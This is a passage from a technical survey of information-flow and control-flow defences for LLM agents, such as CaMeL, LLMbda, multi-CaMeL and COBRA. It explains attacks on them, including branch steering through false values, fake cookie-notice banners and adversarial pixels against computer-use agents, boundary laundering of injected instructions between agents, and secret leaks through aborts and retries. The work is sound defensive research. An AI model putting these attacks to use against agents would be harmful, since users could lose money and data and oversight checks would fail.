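If the user doesn't want a report, nothing reads `note`, and the email doesn't affect what happens to the invoice. The monitor still stops the program at `note = "overdue"`.

A programmer can avoid this by labelling `note` untrusted before the branch. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* calls this kind of step an upgrade statement, which marks a variable even if the program then skips the branch. Upgrading both `wait` and `pay` at the start of the two-variable program would make the last condition untrusted, and the policy would then block the payment. But someone has to work out which variables need upgrading. If a model has just written the plan, the model or an automatic tool would have to do this.

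### Permissive upgrade

Austin and Flanagan later proposed permissive upgrade, which lets the assignment happen but restricts what the program can do with the variable afterwards. It adds a third label, P, for "partially leaked". For two levels, trusted and untrusted, the label of x after an assignment depends on the pc, the old label of x and the label m of the new value:

- If the pc is trusted, x gets the label m.
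- If the pc and x are both untrusted, x gets m ⊔ untrusted.
- If the pc is untrusted and x is trusted, x gets P.

P means that restricted data influenced the variable in this run, but that the variable may have a trusted label in another run. Anything computed from a P value is also P. The program may store and copy P values, but the monitor stops it if it is about to branch on one.

The program with the unused note now finishes, because no condition depends on `note`. The two-variable program still stops when the invoice is overdue, but only at `if wait`, after `wait` has been labeled P. Bichhawat and colleagues describe permissive upgrade as strictly more permissive than the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, and say it gives the same guarantee for any two runs that both finish.

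Austin and Flanagan worked out permissive upgrade for two levels and suggested applying it separately to each part of a combined label. This covers labels that combine integrity and confidentiality, as well as sets of permitted readers. For arbitrary lattices, Bichhawat and colleagues add a partially leaked version A* of every label A. If a variable is labelled A*, then A is a lower bound on the ordinary labels it may have in other runs. This complicates the definitions, particularly the one that determines when two memories look the same to an observer.

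### Analysing both branches

Hybrid monitors combine run-time labels with an analysis of the program's code. When a program reaches a conditional, the monitor checks both branches for assignments, including the branch that won't run. Where the branches rejoin, it raises the label of every variable that either branch could have changed.

In the two-variable program, this makes `wait` untrusted after the first conditional, whatever the email contains. The second condition is therefore untrusted in both runs, so `pay` becomes untrusted after the second conditional. The policy then blocks the call to `send_money` because the pc is untrusted. The monitor doesn't have to stop the program at an assignment, and the labels are the same in both runs.

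*First-order Gradual Information Flow Types with Gradual Guarantees* (2020) finds that a traditional hybrid monitor is more precise on a small program than either permissive upgrade or the no-sensitive-upgrade rule. The paper's own monitor changes labels before it executes the branch, rather than where the branches meet. If a variable's label is fixed in advance and too low, this monitor stops at the first branch, so it is less permissive than the other monitors for such variables.

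Analysing code that doesn't run also produces false alarms. If the branch on `overdue` contains `if invoice.amount < 0: pay = False`, a simple analysis marks `pay` as untrusted even though no invoice has a negative amount. The analysis also needs the code of both branches and of any functions they call that can change shared variables.

Garby and colleagues chose run-time tracking because their agents generate and run new code during execution. They compare this to JavaScript's `eval`, which runs text as code that an analysis done beforehand can't examine. This is a good reason to use run-time tracking in a language where a model's reply can become new code. It is a weaker reason for CaMeL, whose privileged model finishes the plan before the interpreter starts to run it, so a tool could scan both branches of each conditional first.

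### The same rule for a conversation

Garby and colleagues largely avoid Fenton's problem for ordinary values in LLMbda, their programming language for agents. A conditional in LLMbda returns a value, as in `let pay = if overdue then true else false`, rather than changing a variable inside a branch. Some branch always produces the value, and the value's label always includes the condition's label.

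The conversation with the model is different, because each message changes it. A branch that doesn't send a message leaves the conversation as it was, just as a skipped assignment leaves a variable unchanged. LLMbda therefore applies the no-sensitive-upgrade rule to the conversation's label, λ(conversation). A program may send a message only if

pc ⊑ λ(conversation).

If the check passes, the conversation's new label is the join of its old label and the message's label.

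Garby and colleagues demonstrate the rule with a short program that first tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret value is true, the program sends a second message telling the model to set x to true. It then asks the model for x. In the run they show, the secret is true, and the interpreter stops the program at the second message because the pc is secret and the conversation is public.

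Allowing the message would cause no problem in that run, since the conversation and the model's answer would both become secret. But if the secret were false, the program would never send the second message. The conversation would stay public, and the model's answer that x is false would reveal the secret under a public label.

The invoice agent could make the same mistake by telling its planning model "INV-17 is urgent" only if the email says so, then asking which invoices to pay. If the email says "no hurry", the agent sends no such message, so the conversation and the model's list of payments both stay trusted, even though the missing message influenced the list. The program can avoid this by sending the value of `overdue` in every run. The pc is trusted at that point, so the check passes. The untrusted value then makes the conversation untrusted whatever the email says.

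The restriction applies to every program in the language, including code that a model writes. Garby and colleagues prove that evaluating an expression either leaves the conversation unchanged or runs under a pc that may flow to the conversation's label both before and after the evaluation.

### A stop that depends on the email

The no-sensitive-upgrade rule prevents a run from finishing with a wrong label, but the email can still determine whether the run finishes. In the one-variable program, the monitor stops execution at `pay = False` if the invoice isn't overdue. If it is overdue, the program skips that line, `pay` stays trusted, and the payment goes through as a trusted call. The supplier's email still determines whether the payment is made. Permissive upgrade has the same result, but the program stops one line later, at `if pay`.

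Neither outcome violates termination-insensitive noninterference, which compares two runs only if both finish, and every run of this program that finishes makes the payment. Vassena and colleagues point out that a stopped run satisfies the theorem trivially. The explanation of the rule in *Information Flow Control in WebKit's JavaScript Bytecode* (2014) treats a stopped run and a finished one as equivalent, on the assumption that the observer can't tell whether the program has terminated.

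That assumption is harder to accept when a program has effects before it finishes, because the supplier can see whether the money has arrived. Analysing both branches works better for this program. It marks `pay` as untrusted in either case, so the policy refuses the payment if the invoice is overdue. If the invoice isn't overdue, the program makes no payment. The refusal still happens only when the email says the invoice is overdue.

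## How untrusted data selects steps in a fixed plan

A policy that requires a trusted context for every payment blocks payment of the invoice, even though the user asked for a payment that depends on the supplier's email. Some agent designers therefore aim for a weaker property, in which untrusted data can determine which steps of a trusted plan run but cannot add new ones.

### Control-flow integrity for agents

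In systems security, control-flow integrity (CFI) means that a program can follow only the execution paths that a predefined policy permits. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapt the idea to agents. They define a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools an agent calls and in what order, given the results of earlier calls. By their definition, an agent satisfies CFI if it stays within a control-flow plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions.

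A little notation separates CFI from noninterference. Let t be the trusted information, u the untrusted results that tools return, and π_t the plan that the privileged model writes from t. If the trusted results stay the same, the agent makes the calls π_t(u). CFI requires only that u has no influence on which plan π_t is. Noninterference for the agent's calls also requires that

π_t(u) = π_t(u′) for every u and u′.

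In the invoice program, π_t(u) has two possible values. The agent either looks up the invoice, reads the email, pays and notifies the user, or it does the same without paying. The email can't change the payee, add a second transfer or forward the user's mailbox, so CFI holds. But the supplier determines whether the agent pays.

In branch steering, an attacker uses untrusted data to make an agent take a harmful branch that its trusted plan already contains. A false value such as "overdue" contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for injected commands won't detect it.

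### Loop counts

Untrusted data can also determine how often a planned step runs. Suppose the user tells the agent to pay one instalment for every month that the supplier lists as overdue:

```python
months = ask_model("Which months are overdue?", email, list)   # untrusted
for month in months:
    send_money(invoice.payee, invoice.instalment)   # both arguments trusted
```

If one month is overdue but the email lists twelve, the user pays twelve instalments. Each payment sends the right amount to the right account, so a policy that checks each call's arguments separately accepts all twelve. The plan also satisfies control-flow integrity (CFI), because it contains the loop. CaMeL's ban on arbitrary `while` loops doesn't help, because this loop always finishes, though the supplier chooses how many times it runs. A program-counter label, however, would mark every payment as untrusted.

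A loop that can run from 0 to n times has n + 1 possible outcomes, so the number of passes carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits. With n = 1, this is the single bit carried by the original `if`. With n = 12, it is about 3.7 bits, and with n = 1,023, it is 10 bits. If the plan sets no maximum, there is no such bound.

The same count applies to secrets. If an agent sends the supplier one identical message for each unpaid bill in the user's private records, the supplier can learn the number of bills by counting the messages. A branch inside the loop reveals more. If each pass makes one of two different calls, twelve passes or fewer can produce 2¹³ − 1 = 8,191 different sequences, so someone who sees the order of the calls can learn almost 13 bits.

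For integrity, the number of bits is a poor measure of harm. Raising the maximum number of payments from one to twelve increases the capacity from 1 bit to 3.7 bits but multiplies the possible loss by twelve. A limit on the total amount paid would protect the user more directly than a limit on the information the loop carries.

### Fake buttons and altered pixels

Branch steering is a larger problem for computer-use agents, which operate a computer by viewing the screen, clicking and typing. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents. The privileged model writes the whole program without seeing the screen, and the program calls a quarantined vision model for information. One function, `find`, takes a description such as "cookie popup" and returns screen coordinates. Another, `verify_hypothesis`, checks a prediction about the screen and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN,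 and the program picks a branch based on the result.

Because the privileged model can't see the screen, it has to plan for possibilities such as a closed browser, a missing button or an unexpected page. Foerster and colleagues found that the agents' plans for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and web browser tasks, averaged 39.7 branches, 24.2 of which depended on output from the quarantined model. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark whose agents call structured tools for services such as email and banking, averaged 3.7 branches, 1.9 of which depended on such output.

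In the experiments, the attacker can place advertisements or control some web pages, and can roughly predict the plan. In one attack, an advertising banner contains a fake cookie notice. Plans for browsing tasks usually look for a cookie notice early and click to accept it. The vision model returns the coordinates of the fake notice, and the click takes the agent to the attacker's page.

Advertising networks often check where a banner's link leads. To get around this, Foerster and colleagues used two fake cookie notices. The first, on the original page, leads to a harmless site that doesn't check its own banners. The second, on that site, leads to the malicious page. This works because each call to `find` searches the current screen, whether or not it shows the page the plan expects. The user's task must involve visiting more than two pages, so that the plan handles cookies at least twice.

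The other attack alters pixels. Foerster and colleagues optimised a banner at the top of a page on drugs.com so that the vision model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, would choose the wrong link. The agent's task was to find a database of natural products, but the model chose a link to a particular drug, and its output described the drug as a natural product to justify the choice. The optimisation took 2,000 iterations and used the model's internal gradients, which an attacker can't normally get for a closed model. The chosen link was outside the banner, so a rule against clicking on advertisements wouldn't have prevented the click.

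These attacks are not purely implicit flows. The coordinates pass from the vision model to the click, which is an explicit flow. But a policy that required trusted coordinates would block every click, since all coordinates come from the screen. Foerster and colleagues therefore ran the agents without policies and tested whether a second model could catch the attacks:

| Check | What the second model compares | Attack tested | Attacks flagged | Harmless tasks flagged |
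|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOM Consistency | the proposed click and the page's underlying structure (its DOM) | fake cookie notice in a static image banner | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Multi-Modal Consensus | the proposed click and the screenshot | fake cookie notice in an HTML5 banner | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because an attacker can do more with an HTML5 banner. In a static banner, the DOM still marks the area as an advertisement, which Foerster and colleagues say exposes the fake notice, but the check still missed four of the ten attacks. In an HTML5 banner, the attacker writes the markup, and the fake notice replaces the advertisement marking in the DOM. Almost all the false alarms involved real cookie notices, so stricter checks would also stop more legitimate browsing. The pixel attack evaded both kinds of check in an example, but Foerster and colleagues give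 no success rate for it.

Without checks, the cookie attack always succeeded when the plan handled cookies much as the attacker expected. It failed in some runs because the plan searched specifically for a button, which an attacker can't create in a static banner. Restricting what `find` can return could therefore be a more reliable defence than consulting another model.

One of the published plans also shows that the number of actions can vary even when the number of passes is fixed. It loops over four descriptions of a cookie button, and after a successful click, the remaining passes call a function that does nothing. The number of clicks, from zero to four, therefore depends on the screen and can carry up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits.

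### How the plan limits the harm

Foerster and colleagues argue that CFI still makes serious attacks harder, because the attacker can use only actions that are already in the plan. Redirecting an agent to a malicious page, or making its task fail, can take a single false answer from `find`. Stealing money requires a task that already includes a transfer, an agent logged in at the right moment, and at least two consistent false answers, such as one for the recipient field and one for the confirmation button. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads the data and sends something out.

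Their estimate for transfers applies to an attacker who wants to change the recipient. In the invoice example, the supplier is already the recipient, so one false answer to "Is it overdue?" triggers the payment.

### Limits for each branch

In Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, the defence consists of limits on what each branch may do. Their system, COBRA, works as follows:

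1. The privileged model writes a branching program before the agent reads any untrusted content.
2. Ordinary code parses the program to find its branches and actions. The privileged model then lists the websites, tools and values that each branch may use.
3. During the run, the quarantined model reads values from the screen in a required format, such as a number or a date, and the interpreter evaluates the branch condition.
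4. The limits of the chosen branch combine with those of any branch around it, and lapse when execution leaves the branch.
5. Two proxies, which are programs between the agent and outside services, check every web request and every tool call made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface for tools.

COBRA checks requests because it can't tell from a click alone what the click will do. If a branch permits a price of $40, the web proxy blocks a request containing a price of $80, whichever button the agent clicked.

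Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, a benchmark with 101 tasks and 199 attack cases. On the 74 cases that other computer-use agents could run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against the dual-LLM agent of Foerster and colleagues. None of the 199 succeeded against COBRA. When Zingrillo and colleagues switched off the component that each group of attacks targeted, 87.6% succeeded. In 138 runs without attacks, COBRA blocked legitimate actions four times.

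Untrusted data can still choose branches despite the 0% figure, because the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action violates the limits in force at that point. Zingrillo and colleagues define data-flow integrity more strictly, requiring that untrusted data have no influence on which authorised branch runs. But COBRA lets an attacker's value select a branch if the value satisfies the plan's constraints. Even if the payment branch in the invoice task permitted only one payment, of the recorded amount to the recorded payee, a false "overdue" would still trigger that payment without breaking any rule.

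This evaluation also assumes a weaker attacker than Foerster and colleagues do. The attacker knows how COBRA works but can't inspect the plan or adapt to it, whereas the cookie attack depends on predicting the plan. Zingrillo and colleagues designed each group of attacks to test a particular component of COBRA, so results on other benchmarks are a better guide to COBRA's weaknesses.

One of these is WASP, which tests prompt injection on websites. COBRA can distinguish between operations on the same site only if it has an approved sitemap, a machine-readable list of what the site lets users do. Websites rarely publish these. Without sitemaps, COBRA restricted only which sites the agent could contact, so it blocked the five attacks that crossed to another site but none of the 14 that stayed on the same site. For example, when a user asked for a comment on a GitLab issue, an injection could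 make the agent add a deploy key, which grants access to a code repository. With approved sitemaps, COBRA blocked all 19 attacks. Two further attacks depended on the meaning of text in a permitted comment, which no rule about requests can check.

The proxies cannot catch some of the remaining failures. In 13 of 1,223 cases from MCPTox, a benchmark of malicious tools, the harmful call was identical to a legitimate one, and the compromised server did something different with it. An email program that sends mail directly or a desktop application that writes to disk also bypasses both proxies. If a checkout request lists only item numbers, the total price appears only on the screen, where an advertisement can imitate it.

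### A plan with a branch for every tool

CFI protects a user only if the plan excludes something the attacker wants. Garby and colleagues found a case in which the plan excluded almost nothing. They reran CaMeL, without its policy checks, on AgentDojo's banking tasks and divided the 144 combinations of task and attack into two groups. In 97, the attack needs tool calls or file reads that the plan for the user's task should never contain. In the other 47, the planned steps could be enough to carry out the attack.

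CFI should stop every attack in the group of 97, but two trials succeeded. Both involved a task that tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model couldn't see the file, so it wrote a loop that could carry out whatever the file asked for. A simplified plan of this kind looks like this:

```python
for step in ask_model("List the steps in this file", file, list):
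    if step.action == "send_money":
        send_money(step.recipient, step.amount)
    elif step.action == "update_password":
        update_password(step.password)
    # one further branch for each remaining tool
```

The privileged model wrote this plan from trusted information, and the agent always follows it, so CFI holds. But the file acts as a program that the plan interprets. The banking tasks offer eleven tools, so five passes can produce 11⁵ = 161,051 different sequences of calls, and varying the arguments allows even more.

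The dual-LLM design normally can't perform tasks in which untrusted data specifies the steps. This plan performs them only by giving up the design's protection. CaMeL's policies could still block the calls because the arguments come from the file, and Garby and colleagues report that every attack failed once they turned the policies on.

Most plans fall somewhere between the invoice program and this loop, and developers have a practical reason to add branches. When Foerster and colleagues taught the privileged model to verify the screen and plan for failures, the average number of branches rose from 11.3 to 39.7, and the number of tasks the agent completed within three attempts rose from 11 to 35 out of 60. Each added branch is another point where untrusted data can select the next step, but the formal statement of CFI stays the same.

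### CFI when agents call other agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues show that a multi-agent system can lack CFI even when each of its agents has it. They built a system in which one agent passed tasks to a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL without policies. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outside address.

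The database agent and the parent agent kept to their original plans. But the parent inserted the database text into its instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent's privileged model treated everything in that instruction as trusted, and wrote a plan that sent the Slack message and also emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

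They also prove a general version. Suppose users can request any plan that passes a tool's result to another tool or agent. Then a system of two or more agents, arranged as parents and children, violates CFI if any of its tools returns untrusted data. If a parent has the tool, it can put the result into its instruction to a child. If only a child has the tool, the parent can call the child, then call it again with an instruction that includes the first answer. In both cases, the child makes its plan from an instruction that contains untrusted text.

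Multi-CaMeL prevents this by not letting a child's instruction depend on tool output, so each child's plan depends only on trusted text. Replacing every call to a child with that child's plan gives one large plan based only on trusted information, so the whole system satisfies CFI.

To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for multi-agent systems and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate protection used boundary laundering. The test provides less evidence about branch steering, since many AgentDojo attacks need actions that the user's task doesn't involve.

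Multi-CaMeL also allows a parent to send "Pay INV-17" to a payments agent if the email says the invoice is overdue, and "Archive INV-17" otherwise. Peters-Gill and colleagues regard this as branch steering within the plan, not as a violation of CFI. But this case complicates the stronger interpreter they call for. With an ordinary program-counter label, both instructions would be untrusted, and the interpreter would refuse them. If it accepted any text assembled from constants, a loop could copy the email's text into an instruction character by character. To allow the choice but prevent the copying, the interpreter would need to limit how many different instructions the email can produce.

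### CFI compared with noninterference

Peters-Gill and colleagues compare CFI with termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference (TIPNI), which lets untrusted input change the probabilities of an agent's outputs only by affecting whether runs finish. TIPNI forbids branch steering, which CFI allows. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave a formal comparison to future work.

An agent can satisfy TIPNI for its trusted outputs and still violate CFI, so CFI is not simply a weaker version of TIPNI. Peters-Gill and colleagues apply TIPNI to all of an agent's actions and outputs, but Garby and colleagues' theorem can be applied to the trusted outputs alone. In LLMbda, an agent may read the supplier's email and generate new code in response, provided that the code affects only untrusted outputs. The agent then satisfies TIPNI for trusted outputs but violates CFI, because untrusted text influenced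 the code.

CFI is best justified for tasks like the invoice payment. The user wants the payment to depend on the email, which TIPNI forbids unless the program endorses the answer. CFI permits the payment but still prevents the email from adding a transfer to a stranger. With CFI, the user or another program can also inspect the complete plan before anything happens.

But this argument assumes that the user would accept every branch in the plan, whoever chooses between them. This assumption is reasonable for the invoice program, less so for a routine that clicks on anything resembling a cookie notice, and clearly wrong for the loop with a branch for every tool. To judge what CFI provides for a given plan, a reviewer needs to know which actions depend on untrusted conditions. In the invoice program, only the payment does. An average computer-use plan from Foerster and colleagues has about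 24 branches to check.

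## Errors, aborts and retries

A trusted plan limits which actions the supplier's email can select, but the email may still stop the plan partway through. A date the program can't read causes an error, and a refused payment can end the run. Most information-flow guarantees don't cover this kind of influence. This gap does limited damage if a program runs once, but agents often retry after a failure.

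### Comparing only runs that finish

Termination-insensitive noninterference (TINI) requires noninterference only between runs that both finish. For a program P with a public input p and a secret input s, the requirement is that, for every p, s and s′,

if P(p, s) and P(p, s′) both finish, then public(P(p, s)) = public(P(p, s′)).

If either run doesn't finish, the definition places no condition on the pair. A program that loops forever when the bank balance is zero, and otherwise outputs "done", therefore satisfies TINI.

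Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008) point out in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* that an uncaught exception or a memory overflow can stop a program from finishing, just as an infinite loop can. A policy block in LLMbda has the same effect, because a failed `assert` leaves the program with no way to continue. LLMbda's interpreter also has a step budget, and a run that exhausts it has no result. Similarly, an agent that reaches its token or spending limit ends without a result.

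A failure counts as not finishing only if it ends the program that the monitor is tracking, so the exception doesn't apply to errors the program handles. For example, when LLMbda can't parse a model's reply, it returns the error message as an ordinary value with the conversation's label, and the program continues. The monitor can then track the influence as usual.

Full noninterference would also forbid the secret from affecting whether the program finishes. To enforce this, a tool has to either prove that every loop with a secret condition ends, which is difficult, or reject all such loops. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (Cecchetti, 2025) describes another approach, which accepts the loop but forbids any publicly visible operation after it. These rules would severely restrict agents, because almost any tool call can fail. After a step that might fail depending on the balance, an agent could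 send nothing to the supplier for the rest of the task.

*Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022) compares two small programs that show what the exception permits. Both output 1, run some code that depends on a secret, and output 1 again. In one, the code finishes only if the secret is zero or less, so the second output reveals that it is. The other leaks nothing. A termination-insensitive analysis accepts the leaky program so that it can also accept the harmless one.

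Whether this is a good trade depends partly on who wrote the code. *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification* (Bay and Askarov, 2020) says the weaker guarantee can be reasonable for code that nobody expects to exploit the gap aggressively, but that untrusted code calls for the stronger one. A CaMeL plan is closer to the first kind of code, because the privileged model writes it before any untrusted data arrives. Code that a model writes after reading the supplier's email is untrusted. LLMbda allows both kinds and gives them the same guarantee, a probabilistic version of TINI.

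### How much a stop can reveal

If a program gives a single output at the end, it can leak at most one bit by not finishing. For a given public input, every run that finishes has the same output, so an observer sees either that output or nothing. Suppose an agent stops with an error when the balance is too low to pay an invoice, and otherwise sends the supplier the message "request received". If no message arrives, the supplier learns that the balance is too low, which may be the fact the user most wanted to hide.

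The same argument has often served to dismiss termination leaks altogether. Askarov and colleagues cite a claim in Andrew Myers's 1999 paper on JFlow, a version of Java with information-flow labels, that a program can leak no more than one bit per execution by running out of memory. They show that the argument fails if a program produces output before it stops. Their example, adapted here to a 20-bit secret, is:

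```python
for guess in range(2**20):
    publish(guess)
    if guess == secret:
        while True:
            pass
```

The program publishes 0, 1, 2 and so on up to the secret, then publishes nothing more. According to Askarov and colleagues, three information-flow tools for Java, Caml and Ada accept programs like this one. The tools allow publishing inside the outer loop because the loop's condition is public, and they allow the branch on the secret because it neither assigns nor outputs anything. They would reject a loop that counts up to the secret, even though it publishes the same numbers, because its condition is secret.

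The definition of TINI above also needs repair for such programs. If a program publishes the secret outright and then loops forever, no run finishes, so the definition accepts it. Askarov and colleagues therefore state the property in terms of what an observer knows. Let k(ℓ₁…ℓₙ) be the set of secrets that could have led to the outputs ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. Their version requires that

k(ℓ₁…ℓₙ) = the union of k(ℓ₁…ℓₙ₋₁ℓ′) over every possible next output ℓ′.

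The right-hand side is what the observer would know after learning only that an nth output exists. The equation means that the content of the output adds nothing to this knowledge. The program that publishes its secret does not satisfy the equation, because the content of its first output identifies the secret.

A deterministic program with a given public input therefore has one fixed sequence of outputs, and the secret determines only where the sequence stops. An observer who watches for up to t outputs can distinguish at most t + 1 stopping points and so learns at most log₂(t + 1) bits. To learn all 20 bits of the secret, the observer may have to watch about a million outputs.

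Askarov and colleagues prove that an attacker can do no better than this brute-force search. If the secret has N bits, no program that satisfies their version of TINI can reliably reveal it in time polynomial in N. If all 2ᴺ values are also equally likely, an observer who sees a polynomial number of outputs gains only a negligible advantage in guessing the secret. Because there are only t + 1 stopping points, the observer's best guess is right with probability at most (t + 1)/2ᴺ, compared with 1/2ᴺ for a blind guess. After 1,000 outputs, the chance of guessing a 20-bit secret is about 1 in 1,000.

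These results cover an attacker who knows the program and can tell when it has stopped for good. But they assume that the program is deterministic, that the attacker sees only one run, and that output timing carries no information. The guessing result also assumes that every value is equally likely, which is unrealistic for a bank balance. An attacker who knows roughly what the user earns could have a program start counting at a plausible figure. A polynomial bound also gives little protection to small secrets, since a program can count through all 10,000 four-digit PINs quickly. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) therefore limits the usual justification, that such leaks take exponential time, to complex secrets and certain settings.

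### Progress during a run

An agent's tool calls take effect while the agent is running, so an observer can learn from how far it gets as well as whether it finishes. For programs that produce output as they run, *Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies* (2015) recommends distinguishing progress-sensitive from progress-insensitive security, and notes that most enforcement mechanisms provide only the progress-insensitive kind.

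Cecchetti defines progress-insensitive and progress-sensitive noninterference by comparing runs whose inputs differ only in their secrets. The progress-insensitive version allows one run to stop producing visible events earlier than the other, but the two sequences of events must match up to that point. The progress-sensitive version requires every sequence of visible events that occurs in one run to occur in the other, so neither run may stop producing visible events while the other continues.

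The difference between progress-insensitive and progress-sensitive security is a property that Cecchetti calls leakage-free progress. It requires the visible events so far to determine whether another one will follow. The counting program is progress-insensitively secure but lacks leakage-free progress, because only the secret determines whether 6 follows 5. A program that publishes its secret and then ends has leakage-free progress, since there is always exactly one output, but it is insecure. Cecchetti proves that a program is progress-sensitively secure exactly when it is progress-insensitively secure and has leakage-free progress.

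### Retries

The brute-force bound no longer applies if an attacker can observe several runs. *Multi-run security* (Birgisson and Sabelfeld, 2011) gives the example of a program that loops forever if a chosen bit of the secret is 1 and finishes otherwise. The attacker chooses the bit through a public input. Each run reveals one bit, which TINI permits, so running the program once for each bit reveals the whole secret.

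| Secret | One run that counts up to the secret | Repeated runs that each reveal one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | up to 1,048,576 outputs | 20 runs |
| 40 bits | up to 1.1 trillion outputs | 40 runs |
| 16-digit card number | up to 10¹⁶ outputs | 54 runs |

Birgisson and Sabelfeld tried this on a program that Jif, JFlow's successor, had certified as secure. On an ordinary desktop computer, a short script extracted about one bit per second, so they estimate that extracting a card number would take less than a minute. By contrast, counting through all possible card numbers at a thousand outputs per second would take about 300,000 years.

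CaMeL retries a task when a plan fails. Its interpreter tracks labels within each attempt, but the loop that starts the next attempt is ordinary Python outside the interpreter. Garby and colleagues point out that each retry starts with clean labels, even though it depends on how the previous attempt ended. If a policy block depends on a secret, each attempt can reveal another bit. An outsider can learn this bit without seeing the block, because the next plan may differ depending on whether the last one failed. The interpreter has no record that this difference came from a secret, so a later public message can disclose it.

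Repeating the same plan on the same data would give the same answer, so the attempts have to test different facts about the secret. An honest planner would not normally produce such a series of plans, so an attacker would need to influence the planner between attempts, which error messages could make possible. If the program can't find a date in the supplier's email and the error message quotes the email, the supplier's words reach the privileged model, which the dual-LLM design is supposed to prevent.

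According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's designers acknowledge the problem and censor error messages to reduce it, but offer no formal guarantee. Removing the quoted text closes an explicit flow, but the next attempt still depends on whether the last one failed, which carries up to one bit. If a censored message still distinguishes between k kinds of error, an attempt has k + 1 possible outcomes, counting success, and can reveal up to log₂(k + 1) bits. Limiting the number of attempts would at least restore a bound on the total leak. If each attempt reveals only whether it failed, ten attempts leak at most ten bits.

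### Security over many runs

Termination-sensitive noninterference would prevent leaks over repeated runs, because no single run would leak anything. Since it is so restrictive, Birgisson and Sabelfeld seek a compromise. They consider a service that researchers can query repeatedly for statistics from a medical database. The program and the secret stay the same, but the attacker chooses a new public input for each run.

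After one run with input p, the attacker knows that the secret s lies in the set

k(p) = {s′ : P(p, s′) = P(p, s)},

where not finishing counts as one of the possible results. After trying every input, the attacker knows that it lies in the intersection K of all these sets. A policy divides the possible secrets into groups whose members the attacker must not be able to tell apart. The program is multi-run secure if K always contains the whole of the secret's group. Birgisson and Sabelfeld also measure the leak. If K can take at most n different values as the secret varies, the program is k-bit secure with k = log₂ n.

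Suppose the invoice agent stops if the balance is below $500, a threshold the user chose. K is then either every balance below $500 or every balance from $500 up, so the program is 1-bit secure however often it runs. Now suppose the agent stops if the balance is below the amount stated in the supplier's email. If the supplier can tell whether the agent stopped, 20 emails with suitably chosen amounts reveal a balance between $0 and $10,485.75 to the cent, because there are 2²⁰ possible balances in that range and each email halves the number remaining.

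To prevent this, Birgisson and Sabelfeld built a type system, a set of rules that a tool checks before the program runs. It forbids any loop condition that depends on both secret data and data the attacker controls. The test against $500 passes because only the user controls that figure, but the test against the emailed amount fails. Programs that pass leak at most one bit beyond what the policy allows, no matter how many times the attacker reruns them.

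CaMeL's retries fit this model if we treat the interpreter as the fixed program and each new plan as its public input. Then, if an attacker could have influenced a plan, the rule would forbid that plan from failing because of a secret. CaMeL can't currently apply the rule because it doesn't label a new plan with the data that caused the previous one to fail.

### Suppressing trusted actions

For integrity, TINI requires two runs that differ only in untrusted data to perform the same trusted actions if both finish. It requires nothing if either run doesn't finish, so untrusted data may stop an agent and suppress every trusted action still to come. *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* mentions that untrusted data, like secret data, can change whether a program terminates.

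Suppose the user asks the agent to save the due date from the supplier's email and then pay the rent:

```python
email = read_latest_email(invoice.supplier)   # untrusted
due = parse_date(email)                       # untrusted; fails if there is no date
save_note(due)                                # accepts untrusted data
send_money(landlord, rent)                    # trusted call, trusted arguments
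```

The last line isn't inside a branch, so the program-counter label is trusted and the call passes every check. But if the email contains no date, the program stops at the second line and the agent doesn't pay the rent. TINI allows this because one of the two runs doesn't finish. The supplier can keep the agent from reaching the payment, but can't change it or add another. More generally, under progress-insensitive noninterference, untrusted data can stop a sequence of trusted actions early but can't alter, reorder or extend it.

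A policy block can have the same effect. Suppose the policy in the original invoice program permits only trusted calls, and a refused call ends the run. If the email says "no hurry", the agent skips the payment and notifies the user that it has checked the invoice. If the email says "overdue", the policy refuses the payment, the run ends, and the user gets no notification. The policy prevents the untrusted payment but lets the supplier suppress the notification. If the agent instead skipped the refused call and continued, the user would get the notification either way. The refusal would then need an untrusted label so that no later trusted action could depend on it.

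The damage can be worse if a run stops between two actions that belong together. An agent rescheduling a payment might cancel the old payment, look up the new date in the supplier's email, and then schedule the new payment. If the email has no usable date, the agent stops after the cancellation, and no payment is scheduled for the invoice.

Progress-sensitive enforcement wouldn't necessarily help. A monitor could treat everything after `parse_date` as untrusted, because the program reaches those lines only if the email contains a date. The policy would then refuse the rent payment in every run, which would remove the supplier's influence over the payment but leave the user's rent unpaid.

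Changing the program is more useful. If the agent pays the rent before it opens the email, a later failure can't prevent the payment. When the order can't change, `parse_date` can return "unknown" as an untrusted value instead of failing, so the program continues. Neither change protects against an email so long that it exhausts the agent's budget, unless reading the email has its own budget.

Within a single run, untrusted data can only cut a list of trusted actions short, but with an untracked retry loop it can also cause them to be repeated. Suppose the agent pays the invoice and then fails to read the supplier's receipt. If it starts again from the beginning, it may pay a second time, which benefits a supplier who sends an unreadable receipt. Garby and colleagues note this danger of repeated side effects when a live run gets stuck.

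### Rehearsing on artificial data

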